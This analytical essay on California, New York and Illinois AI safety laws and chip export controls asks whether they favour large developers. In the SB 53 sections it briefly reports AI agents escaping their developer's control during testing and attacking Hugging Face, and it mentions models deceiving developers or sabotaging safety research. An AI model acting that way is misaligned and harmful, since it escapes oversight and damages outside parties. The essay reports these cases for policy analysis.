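In August 2024, fifteen months after Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency, OpenAI opposed a California bill that stopped well short of licensing. State senator Scott Wiener had introduced Senate Bill 1047 that February. It would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, test for catastrophic risks and hire auditors. Google and Meta also opposed it. Critics said the bill would entrench big technology companies, and supporters replied that those companies were trying to defeat it.

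### What the bill required, and of whom

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 FLOP and that computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. It also covered versions of these models that were fine-tuned (trained further on additional data) with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP costing more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the FLOP thresholds, but not the dollar amounts.

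The bill required a developer, before training a model, to protect it against theft, be able to shut down every copy under the developer's control, and publish a "safety and security protocol", the bill's name for a safety framework. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or an infrastructure cyberattack that did $500 million of damage. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The developer judged the risk itself, but the state attorney general could challenge that judgment in court. From 2026, the developer also had to hire an outside auditor every year.

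If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, and 30% for later violations. The maximum fine for a first violation would be $10 million for a model whose training compute cost $100 million, and $100 million for one that cost $1 billion. These fines rose with the cost of training, whereas audit fees are a heavier expense for a smaller company. The bill also voided contracts that shifted a developer's liability to its customers, including startups, although developers could still have passed on their expenses by raising prices.

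The bill probably covered no developers when the legislature voted on it. In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) described the models it targeted as "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm that opposed the bill, counted three models trained with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP: Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and, probably, OpenAI's GPT-4. It also cited an estimate that training compute was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a developer that had just used 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP would pass the bill's compute threshold of 10^26 in about nine months. The leading developers would therefore have been the first companies covered by the law.

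Later developers might have escaped the bill because computing gets cheaper. If a leader spent $150 million on a training run and the price of computing then halved, a rival could repeat the run for $75 million and fall below the bill's cost threshold, even if its model was just as capable. Such a rule burdens the first developer to reach a given capability, so it would be surprising for a market leader to want it.

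### The case that it would reach startups

Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in nearly 100 AI developers, argued in an August 2 letter that the $100 million threshold was "largely meaningless" because many startups had raised more than that. But investors' money also pays for salaries, failed experiments and several models, while the bill counted only the computing cost of a single model. The firm also cited three models that exceeded 3 × 10^25 FLOP, but that threshold applied to fine-tuned versions of models the bill already covered, and no such versions existed yet.

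The firm was right that the version of the bill it read set no minimum cost for fine-tuning. The legislature added the $10 million minimum later that month. The firm was also right that large companies have "armies of lawyers" while startups must pay outside counsel. That difference would have mattered for a startup trying to build a frontier model, because the bill had no revenue threshold and could have required an audit before the company had sold anything.

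For most startups, the more serious risk came from the bill's effect on Meta. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* explained that many startups build on open-weight models because they cannot afford to train their own. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*, a close reading of the amended text, the original developer stays responsible for any fine-tuned version below the thresholds. That would have burdened Meta most, because it cannot monitor what people do with its open models. If Meta had responded by withholding its next model, startups would have lost a free input, even though the bill placed no duty on them.

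How likely this was depends on how courts would have interpreted "reasonable care", the bill's standard. Open-weight developers particularly feared the shutdown duty, but it applied only to copies the developer controlled. Zvi regards this limit as a special exemption for open models.

### OpenAI, Google, Meta and Musk

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in an August 21 letter to Wiener. It argued mainly that weapons risks are a matter of national security, and that the federal government should regulate frontier models instead of leaving companies with a patchwork of state laws. It supported three federal bills: one to give Congress's backing to the US AI Safety Institute, one to widen access to research computing and one to fund AI education. As the letter describes them, none would have required OpenAI to publish a safety plan or hire an auditor.

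Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to CalMatters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024). In a June letter quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, Meta complained that the bill demanded compliance with standards that did not exist and put unrealistic obligations on open-source providers. Meta had more to lose from the open-source obligations than OpenAI or Google, because it had gone further than either in giving its best models away.

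Unlike the large developers that opposed the bill, Elon Musk, who owns the AI developer xAI, said on August 26 that California should probably pass it, though he called the decision "a tough call." Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz answered that Musk had left California and now supported legislation that would hurt it. Zvi, whose roundup of the debate quotes both men, points out that xAI was still in the state. Musk may have wanted to make trouble for OpenAI, which he had helped found and later fallen out with. But xAI was trying to catch up with the leading developers, so the bill should have worried him if it was really a barrier to challengers.

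### What Anthropic asked for

On July 23, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly's Appropriations Committee that it did not support the bill as written but would if the legislature made a long list of changes. The table compares its requests with the final text. A "covered developer" is one whose model exceeded the thresholds, and Anthropic expected to be one.

| Anthropic's request | Whose burden it lightened | Adopted? |
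|---|---|---|
| Limit penalties before any harm occurs | Every covered developer | Mostly |
| Abolish the planned Frontier Model Division | Every covered developer | Partly; another agency took some of its powers |
| Weigh the quality of a developer's protocol when deciding liability | Developers with good protocols | Yes |
| Publish protocols instead of filing them with the new division | Developers that already published, including Anthropic | Mostly; the attorney general also got a copy |
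| Drop uniform public prices for models and computing | Anthropic, other model sellers and cloud companies | Yes |
| Drop identity checks on large cloud customers | Cloud companies | No |
| Set a minimum cost for fine-tuning of $10 million, or 10% of the original model's cost if higher | Smaller firms that adapt other companies' models | Yes, at $10 million |
| Narrow the whistleblower protections | Every covered developer | Partly |
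| Remove criminal penalties for perjury | Every covered developer | Yes |
| Require less exact descriptions of tests in advance | Every covered developer | Partly |
| Make clear that outsiders may test a model before release | Every covered developer | Yes |
| Stop courts ordering a developer to delete a model | Every covered developer | Partly; the text no longer mentioned deletion |
| Exclude military uses and vaguely defined harms | Every covered developer | Mostly no |
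| Allow 15 days, not 72 hours, to report an incident | Every covered developer | No |

Most of these changes would have helped OpenAI, Google and Meta as much as Anthropic. None would have helped Anthropic alone, and only the one on fine-tuning was mainly for smaller firms. A company trying to raise its rivals' costs has no reason to lobby for changes that make a law cheaper for its closest rivals. The list looks more like that of a company that expected to have to comply with the law and wanted compliance to be manageable.

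But that change also made the original developer responsible again for any fine-tuned version that fell below the new $10 million minimum, which is harder for Meta than for a company that keeps its models on its own servers. The effect would have been small at first. If 10^26 FLOP cost $100 million, then 3 × 10^25 FLOP cost $30 million, so the minimum would have made no difference until the price of computing fell by two-thirds.

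Anthropic's request to remove the pricing section fits the charge of regulatory capture better. The June version of the bill required companies that sold access to covered models, or rented out very large computing clusters, to publish uniform prices, and it barred them from anticompetitive discrimination over price or access. Startups might have been able to buy computing on the same terms as large companies. Anthropic argued that the section had nothing to do with catastrophes and might have unintended effects on the market. That is a fair objection to including it in a safety bill, but removing it relieved large companies of an obligation and deprived small ones of a possible protection.

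Anthropic also stood to gain from the requests about protocols. In a lawsuit after a catastrophe, a court could have considered whether the developer's protocol was worse than those of companies with comparable models. The leading companies' own policies would in effect have become the standard, and Anthropic had written the industry's first. In its letter, Anthropic named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a startup called Magic as others that had adopted a protocol, but did not mention Meta or xAI. The new work would therefore have fallen mainly on companies without one. Whether this matched the risk depends on whether the protocols work, and Anthropic admitted that using its own for the first time had exposed "many ambiguities".

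On August 21, the day of OpenAI's letter, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It called the burden feasible "for companies like ours" and said that the bill largely exempted smaller players. Anthropic thought the amended bill was about halfway between the original and what it had wanted. Zvi estimated that lawmakers had met at least 75% of Anthropic's requests, weighted by importance. Jack Clark stressed that Anthropic's letter was not an endorsement.

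### Can a bill that large companies fight still favour them?

After OpenAI announced its opposition, Zvi asked whether people who had said the bill would give OpenAI and other big companies a permanent monopoly would now take it back. The reasoning is that companies know their own business and would have supported the bill, or at least kept quiet, if it were going to raise their profits. Zvi also quoted the journalist Dylan Matthews, who found it strange that so many reports treated companies' resistance to regulation as odd, but added that their resistance did not prove the bill was good.

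The opposition of OpenAI, Google and Meta is strong evidence against one version of the charge, that they wanted the bill as a barrier. It is much weaker evidence about who would have borne the cost. The large bakery backed a higher minimum wage only because the price of bread rose by more than its own extra cost of 2 cents a loaf. If the price had risen by only 1 cent, the large bakery would have lost 1 cent a loaf and opposed the law, even though the small bakeries, with an extra cost of 20 cents, would have lost 19. A company can oppose a rule that hurts its competitors more, so a critic could consistently say that SB 1047 would have been worse for startups than for Google and that Google was right to fight it.

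The companies may also have been comparing the bill with weaker regulation rather than with none. In that case, their opposition does not show that the bill would have left them worse off than their rivals. OpenAI said it wanted federal rules, and the federal bills it named were much lighter. Zvi challenged it to say whether it would support the same bill if Congress passed it, and OpenAI's letter does not address this. OpenAI did support another California bill, AB 3211, which would have required labels on AI-generated content. It had already developed a watermarking tool for text, so it may have found that requirement easier to meet than some competitors would. Its positions on the two California bills are consistent on paper, because it said in its letter that states could legislate on deepfakes.

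The incumbents did not all have the same interests. Meta's business depended on open weights, while Anthropic's did not. Google also rented out computing power and would have had to check its customers' identities. Meta's opposition therefore cannot rule out that the bill favored Anthropic, which some opponents accused of being behind it. The list of amendments and Anthropic's refusal to support the original bill are better evidence on that question.

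A company's opposition to a bill is weaker evidence of whom it would bind than the bill's text, because companies can misjudge how a law would affect them. More than 130 startup founders signed a letter against SB 1047, organized by the startup incubator Y Combinator, although the bill would have covered almost none of them. Some presumably feared losing open models, but some had misread the text. The signers warned that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse, which Wiener disputed. The criminal penalty in that version of the bill was for lying to the state. Zvi thinks opponents also helped to remove an exemption that could only have narrowed the bill, apparently without realizing what it did.

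### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that focusing only on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous or more so. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting and applied strict standards even to a large model's basic functions.

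Andreessen Horowitz had argued that the bill would reach too many small developers, while the governor said that it reached too few. The bill could not have met both objections. Its $100 million threshold spared startups the cost by leaving their models unexamined. A threshold low enough to cover a dangerous small model would also have covered many harmless ones, whose developers could least afford an audit.

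Newsom seemed to prefer rules based on how people use a model, similar to those OpenAI and Google had lobbied for in Brussels. Zvi objected in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that such rules leave no way to control what users do once an unsafe system exists. This is a serious problem for the catastrophes the bill aimed to prevent, because someone building a weapon will not obey rules on proper use. It is less serious when the user is a hospital or a bank, which a regulator can inspect.

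Newsom began his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he worried that SB 1047 could curtail innovation. He did not say that the bill would protect large companies from competition. He also said that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and a year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law that again singled out large developers.

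## State transparency laws that turn existing company practice into law

Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 on September 29, 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The new law mainly requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report on each new model. It contains no audit requirement, shutdown duty or ban on releasing a dangerous model. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it, writing that the requirements would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many other frontier companies already followed. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

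If Anthropic was right, these laws add work mainly for laggards, and a leading developer could support them without giving up much.

### Who counts as a frontier developer

The final text, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP, including any later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" also exceeds the $500 million revenue threshold, counting affiliates. This matters for xAI, which had small sales of its own in 2025 but had merged that March with the social network X, whose revenue was well above that threshold.

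Lists of "frontier models" are a poor guide to who qualifies under SB 53, because the statute sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP of training compute. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for the bill's last committee hearing, used "frontier" in its everyday sense and gave four examples: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.0, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. At least two were below the threshold. DeepSeek reported that the model underlying R1 used 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion word-pieces of text, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a thirtieth of the threshold. Anthropic has said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model either.

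A single large training run can bring a developer under the law. OpenAI and Anthropic accept that it applies to them, and Google and xAI almost certainly qualified in 2025, given the size of their computing clusters. Meta's status was doubtful because its largest published run, for Llama 3.1 405B, used only about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. But a company qualifies as soon as it starts a run that it intends to take past the threshold, so Meta could not keep competing for long without qualifying. Outsiders cannot directly check which developers qualify, since the law does not require them to disclose their training compute. Illinois's law will help because it requires the state to publish a list of the large frontier developers that file with it from 2027.

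Some of SB 53's duties apply to frontier developers of any revenue. Suppose a startup raises $2 billion and trains a model above the threshold before it has sold anything. It must publish a short report with the model's release date, languages and intended uses, tell the state about serious incidents, avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, and protect whistleblowers. However, the section on fines applies only to large frontier developers, so the state could not use it to fine the startup for a missing report. The startup's employees could still sue it for retaliation.

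### What the law requires, and who already did it

By September 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published safety frameworks. In its endorsement, Anthropic named only Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as having adopted approaches similar to its own. But Meta had published a framework in February 2025, and xAI had finished one in August, after a draft in February. Both companies had lagged behind during the SB 1047 debate, but on paper they had caught up before the new bill passed.

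The companies differed more in how they reported on particular models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before it published a model card, a document describing a model and its tests. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its card in August. The table compares each duty with what these five companies were doing when the bill passed.

| Duty under SB 53 | Who owes it | Practice in September 2025 |
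|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large frontier developers | All five had published one, but no frontier AI law made them follow it |
| Publish basic facts about each new model | All frontier developers | Routine |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments by the day of release | Large frontier developers | Usual at Anthropic and OpenAI; sometimes late at Google and xAI; less detailed at Meta |
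| Send the state summaries of risks from using models internally, normally every three months | Large frontier developers | New for everyone |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and imminent danger to life to the authorities within 24 hours | All frontier developers | New for everyone |
| Make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | Costs an honest company nothing |
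| Protect safety staff who report dangers | All frontier developers; large ones must also run an anonymous channel with monthly updates | Company policies differed; the monthly updates set a new minimum |

Anthropic's description was therefore accurate for the law's main public duties, the framework and the model reports. A developer can satisfy the reporting duty with the model card it already publishes. The confidential filings were new, though summarizing an assessment takes much less work than carrying it out. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) cautioned that companies with safety protocols and model cards might still have to update them.

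### What codification costs a laggard

Suppose that testing models and writing the reports costs a developer $5 million a year, and that the new filings cost another $300,000. A company that already tests and reports would pay an extra $300,000 under the law, while one that does neither would pay an extra $5.3 million. The law would therefore shift relative costs in favour of the first company, even though it requires the same of both.

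The advantage is small, however, because the revenue threshold exempts companies that would find the full duties expensive. A cost of $5.3 million is about 1% of sales for a laggard with revenue just above $500 million, and 0.05% for one with $10 billion. No frontier developer is likely to raise its prices over that, so SB 53 would be a weak way to raise rivals' costs.

A laggard could also spend much less than $5 million. According to the committee analysis, the law sets no particular standard for a framework and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A company could therefore comply with a short, vague document and a few tests, which would keep its costs down but also limit how much safer the law makes it.

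In one respect, the law binds careful companies more tightly than careless ones. A large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, so its legal risk depends on what it promised. One company might promise never to release a model until outside experts have tested it, while another promises to consider outside testing where appropriate. If both skip the testing, only the first has clearly broken the law. Anthropic had written one of the more detailed frameworks, so it took on some of this risk by supporting the bill. The rule also gives every developer a reason to promise less in its framework.

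### Does the law prevent backsliding?

Anthropic's second reason for supporting SB 53 was that, without it, developers of increasingly powerful models might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. On this view, most of the law's effect comes after September 2025. A company that publishes its test results today might want to stop in two years, if a competitor is ahead and the results look bad. If the law prevents that, it binds Anthropic's future choices even though it changed almost nothing when it took effect.

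This is a good argument about disclosure, since a large developer can no longer stop publishing a framework or leave the risk assessments out of its model reports. It is much weaker for the promises inside the framework, because the law lets a company change them whenever it likes, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a version that no longer promised to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards were inadequate. It argued that pausing on its own would do little good while competitors continued. Anthropic had described this kind of competitive pressure when it endorsed SB 53, but the law did not prevent the change. The law probably did not force Anthropic to explain the change either, since the company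 had published earlier revisions voluntarily. SB 53 does prohibit a company from leaving a promise on its website while ignoring it.

The Fortune article *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports an accusation of that kind from the same month. It concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that its own framework required, which were meant to stop such a model from deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

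OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for that kind of independence and relied on proxies. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The state attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. If it sued and won, it could collect at most $1 million per violation.

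The first public allegation of a breach of SB 53 concerned a leading developer with an established framework, which makes it hard to see the law as aimed at laggards. The allegation depended on the framework's exact wording. Whether the law really binds such a company now depends on whether the attorney general is willing to challenge a developer's reading of its own document. Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reported that month that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, was building an AI accountability programme. But the xAI investigation concerned sexual images made without people's consent, which SB 53 does not address.

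### What lawmakers took out

Lawmakers weakened SB 53 between July and September 2025. For a July 16 hearing, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed several additions, including annual outside audits from 2030 and a $100 million revenue threshold to spare smaller startups. By September, lawmakers had removed the audits, raised the revenue threshold to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They had also removed the attorney general's power to redefine which developers the law covered, dropped whistleblower protection for contractors, and made assessments of internal use confidential.

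Only the higher revenue threshold specifically helped smaller companies. A frontier developer with $300 million in sales would have needed a full framework under the July version and now needs only the short report. The other changes helped every large developer. The new maximum fine equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its August 2026 rate of $65 billion a year. Audits would have been a new expense even for companies with good frameworks, so removing the audit requirement brought the bill closer to what those companies already did.

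The committee said lawmakers had narrowed the bill to answer its opponents. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, two industry associations, opposed it outright. Three others, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, opposed it unless lawmakers amended it. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) also attributed the weaker text to lobbying by the technology industry. Anthropic announced its support on September 8, three days after the last amendments. It called for more detail about developers' tests and for regulators to have the power to update the rules, but did not ask lawmakers to restore the audits.

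The July 2025 draft of SB 53 counted a loss of control over a model as a reportable incident if it caused death, injury or property damage. The final text dropped property damage, so a loss of control counts only if someone is hurt or killed. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also count, but only if the episode shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the law did not cover the attack and that Wiener, the law's author, considered this a mistake.

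In August OpenAI said that California should amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) described this as a reversal by a company that had opposed the law. OpenAI would have been among the first companies affected by a wider reporting duty. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, it has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But OpenAI made the request after the attack became public, when tougher rules were likely anyway and opposing them would have looked bad.

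That complaint began a lawsuit against OpenAI in November 2026. It alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies, which resembles a claim under SB 53. But the laws cited at the top of the complaint are California's older statutes on unfair competition and public nuisance, which apply to businesses generally, whatever their revenue or training compute. The California Attorney General's announcement of the suit, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), argued that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments. Comparisons of developers' burdens can easily miss that cost, because outsiders such as Hugging Face pay for the accidents if a safety law requires little of any developer.

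### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments in March 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

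The amendments changed which developers would face the full set of duties. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the original bill covered models that used more than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million worth of computing. The final version adopts California's definitions, including the revenue threshold. A startup that spends $150 million on a training run before making any sales would have faced the full set of duties under the original bill, but now faces only the lighter ones. The amendments also removed the annual audit, which Davis Wright Tremaine's earlier summary, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), still listed.

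Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* found that California and New York now require identical frameworks and transparency reports. A developer that complies in California therefore has little more to write for New York. The comparison in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) shows that the main differences are in enforcement and audits.

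| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Registration with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

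New York may require more than the table suggests. A new office in its Department of Financial Services will have the power to write further rules, which could raise costs for every large developer or only for those with unusual business models. A company that supported the statute cannot know in advance which will happen.

Illinois's law goes furthest and is the best evidence so far that leading developers will accept a rule that adds to their own obligations. It is the first state law to require independent audits of large developers' compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, according to Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI*. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have access to unredacted documents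 and no financial interest in the developer. The developer must publish the report, with redactions where necessary.

Anthropic also helped shape the audit. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reported that amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others by clarifying who could conduct an audit, what it should include and how to protect confidential information. Lawmakers also moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028. These changes make an audit easier for every large developer, including Anthropic's closest rivals.

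The audit will still cost a smaller challenger a larger share of its revenue. If an audit costs $2 million, it would take 0.4% of revenue from a company just over the $500 million threshold and 0.003% from one with $65 billion. Illinois will also charge large developers for the cost of running the law. Each will pay a "pro rata share", which the Act does not define. If six developers split a $3 million budget equally, each would pay $500,000, whatever its size.

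Timing could matter more than the fees. Latham & Watkins expects qualified auditors to be scarce at first, because financial auditors often lack expertise in AI safety and safety researchers often lack experience with formal audits. Today's large developers had almost 18 months between the signing and the first deadline to find an auditor. A company that crosses the revenue line later gets 90 days, and may have to compete for auditors who already work for the leading developers. This is an inconvenience rather than a barrier to entry, because the company can see its revenue rising and prepare.

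### SB 3444, a bill that offered protection

In February 2026, months before SB 315 became law, Illinois senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), as the bill was titled, would have shielded frontier developers from liability for "critical harms", defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm had to result from weapons of mass destruction or from crimes that an AI system committed without meaningful human involvement. To qualify, a developer had to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, follow the protocol before release, and not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

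OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it. OpenAI said the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

SB 3444 offered frontier developers protection from liability if they met its transparency duties. Considering only the burden of those duties, the bill looks like a mild rule that treats all frontier developers alike. A developer that ignored them would have remained as liable as before, so the bill could hardly have left any frontier developer worse off. A company could also meet the conditions by combining a similar protocol with a commitment to the European Union's safety code or a testing agreement with a US federal agency. OpenAI and Anthropic had both already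 signed that code and had such agreements, so Anthropic opposed a benefit it could have claimed with almost no added burden.

The value of the shield depends on how much a developer has to lose. Suppose a model has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that leads to a $10 billion judgment. For a company rich enough to pay, the shield would remove an expected cost of $10 million a year. A startup with $50 million in assets could lose no more than that before going bankrupt, so the shield would be worth about $50,000 a year to it, or 1/200 as much.

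When a law grants a benefit, exempt companies miss out on it. SB 3444 had no revenue threshold and covered any model that used more than 10^26 FLOP or more than $100 million of computing. A startup with a smaller model would have been free of the bill's duties but also left without its liability protection. If its model contributed to the same disaster as a frontier model, the startup would have faced lawsuits that the frontier developer escaped. The protection also covered only developers, so victims might instead have sued the hospital or software company that used the model.

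The strongest argument for limiting liability is that fear of ruinous lawsuits can keep useful products off the market. The United States limits the liability of nuclear power companies for this reason. But those companies must buy insurance and contribute to a shared fund for victims, and SB 3444 created no such fund. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that companies engaged in highly dangerous activities are typically liable whatever their state of mind, so requiring intent or recklessness is a very low standard. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible". Experts told Munis that the bill was unlikely to pass, and the law that Illinois enacted in July contains no such limit on liability.

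Anthropic's opposition may have been principled, but it also suited a company that considers itself safer than its rivals. Under ordinary liability, a more careful developer can expect to pay less. If a careful developer has a one-in-10,000 chance a year of causing the $10 billion disaster and a less careful one has a one-in-1,000 chance, their expected annual costs are $1 million and $10 million. Shielding both from liability would erase the careful company's $9 million advantage, unless a court found its rival reckless.

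SB 3261, the bill that Anthropic supported at the time, would have required public plans for safety and child protection, and made developers liable if their models caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Anthropic does not allow anyone under 18 to use its Claude app and sells mainly to businesses, while OpenAI lets teenagers use ChatGPT. The liability would therefore have fallen much more heavily on OpenAI, though more children were also using OpenAI's products.

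## Export controls and bans on Chinese models

Export controls on AI chips put almost no duties on Anthropic or OpenAI, unlike the state safety laws, which apply to both companies as well as their rivals. Anthropic can buy advanced chips for an American data centre without an export licence, while a Chinese competitor may be unable to buy them at all. Both companies have asked the US government to tighten these controls, and OpenAI has also asked for limits on Chinese models.

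### What Anthropic and OpenAI asked for

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. Amodei argued in an essay that month that export controls had not failed, although to many people R1 suggested they had. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips of several types, some bought before the restrictions and some perhaps through unofficial channels. According to Maginative's *Anthropic’s CEO Defends U.S. Export Controls*, Amodei took this mix as evidence that Chinese companies were finding it harder to get the latest chips at scale.

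Anthropic asked for stronger controls again in a March 2025 submission to the White House, which put it at odds with Microsoft and Nvidia, Semafor reported. That spring it also backed the "diffusion rule", a Biden administration measure that would have capped the number of advanced chips most countries could import. Maginative's *Anthropic Backs US AI Chip Export Controls with Key Recommendations* reported that the company also wanted more money for enforcement.

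In January 2026, as President Trump moved to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, Amodei said in an interview that this was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" (Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’*, 2026). In May, Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, called for action against chip smuggling, Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad and gaps in the controls on chipmaking tools. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei endorsed two bills in Congress, MATCH and OVERWATCH, as a first step. By November, export controls had become part of his plan for slowing AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wanted the United States to seek coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

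In OpenAI's March 2025 submission to the White House, Lehane (2025), the company's head of global affairs, described DeepSeek as "state-subsidized, state-controlled" and warned that the Chinese government could compel it to cause harm. The submission listed a ban on Chinese equipment and "models that violate user privacy and create security risks" as one possible security requirement for data centres in allied and other trusted countries.

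SiliconANGLE (2025) reported this as a request to consider banning the models of DeepSeek and other Chinese firms. The wording is narrower, since it concerns data centres and perhaps only models with those faults. A ban in data centres would still have wide effects, because businesses often run open-weight models on rented servers and could lose them even if downloading remained legal.

OpenAI also used Chinese competition to argue for lighter rules on itself. It asked the government to shield companies from state laws on frontier models and protect their ability to train on copyrighted material, saying Chinese developers would ignore such limits. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* pointed out that OpenAI and Meta were using DeepSeek to justify policies they had wanted before DeepSeek became well known.

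OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) urged policymakers to "strengthen export controls, close known loopholes" and to keep unevaluated frontier models of any origin off federal systems. The two companies now want much the same policy on chips.

### How a chip control works

The US Commerce Department requires a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to certain countries, including China, and can refuse to grant one. A refusal is hard to get around legally because American companies design most of these chips and only a few countries make the tools needed to manufacture them.

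Export controls on chips affect a rival's training first. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, roughly what a good Hopper chip achieves in practice, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 58 days on 50,000 chips and about 290 days on 10,000. The developer with fewer chips could finish the same model, but by then its competitor might have trained several more.

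Developers also need chips to answer customers' requests. If the smaller developer used half its chips for that, its training run would take about 580 days. It could instead keep all its chips for training and turn customers away. One way to avoid this choice is to publish the model's weights so that other people can run it on their own computers, though the developer then earns less from it.

Chinese executives have confirmed that the shortage hurts their companies. CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes Wang Qi, a vice-president of Tencent's cloud business, who in 2025 called limited computing resources "the most severe problem". DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that chip bans were a problem for the company but money was not. He has also said that the restrictions force Chinese companies to use two to four times the computing power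 for the same results. Complaining might help get the controls lifted, but executives would also have reason to reassure investors that the controls did not matter.

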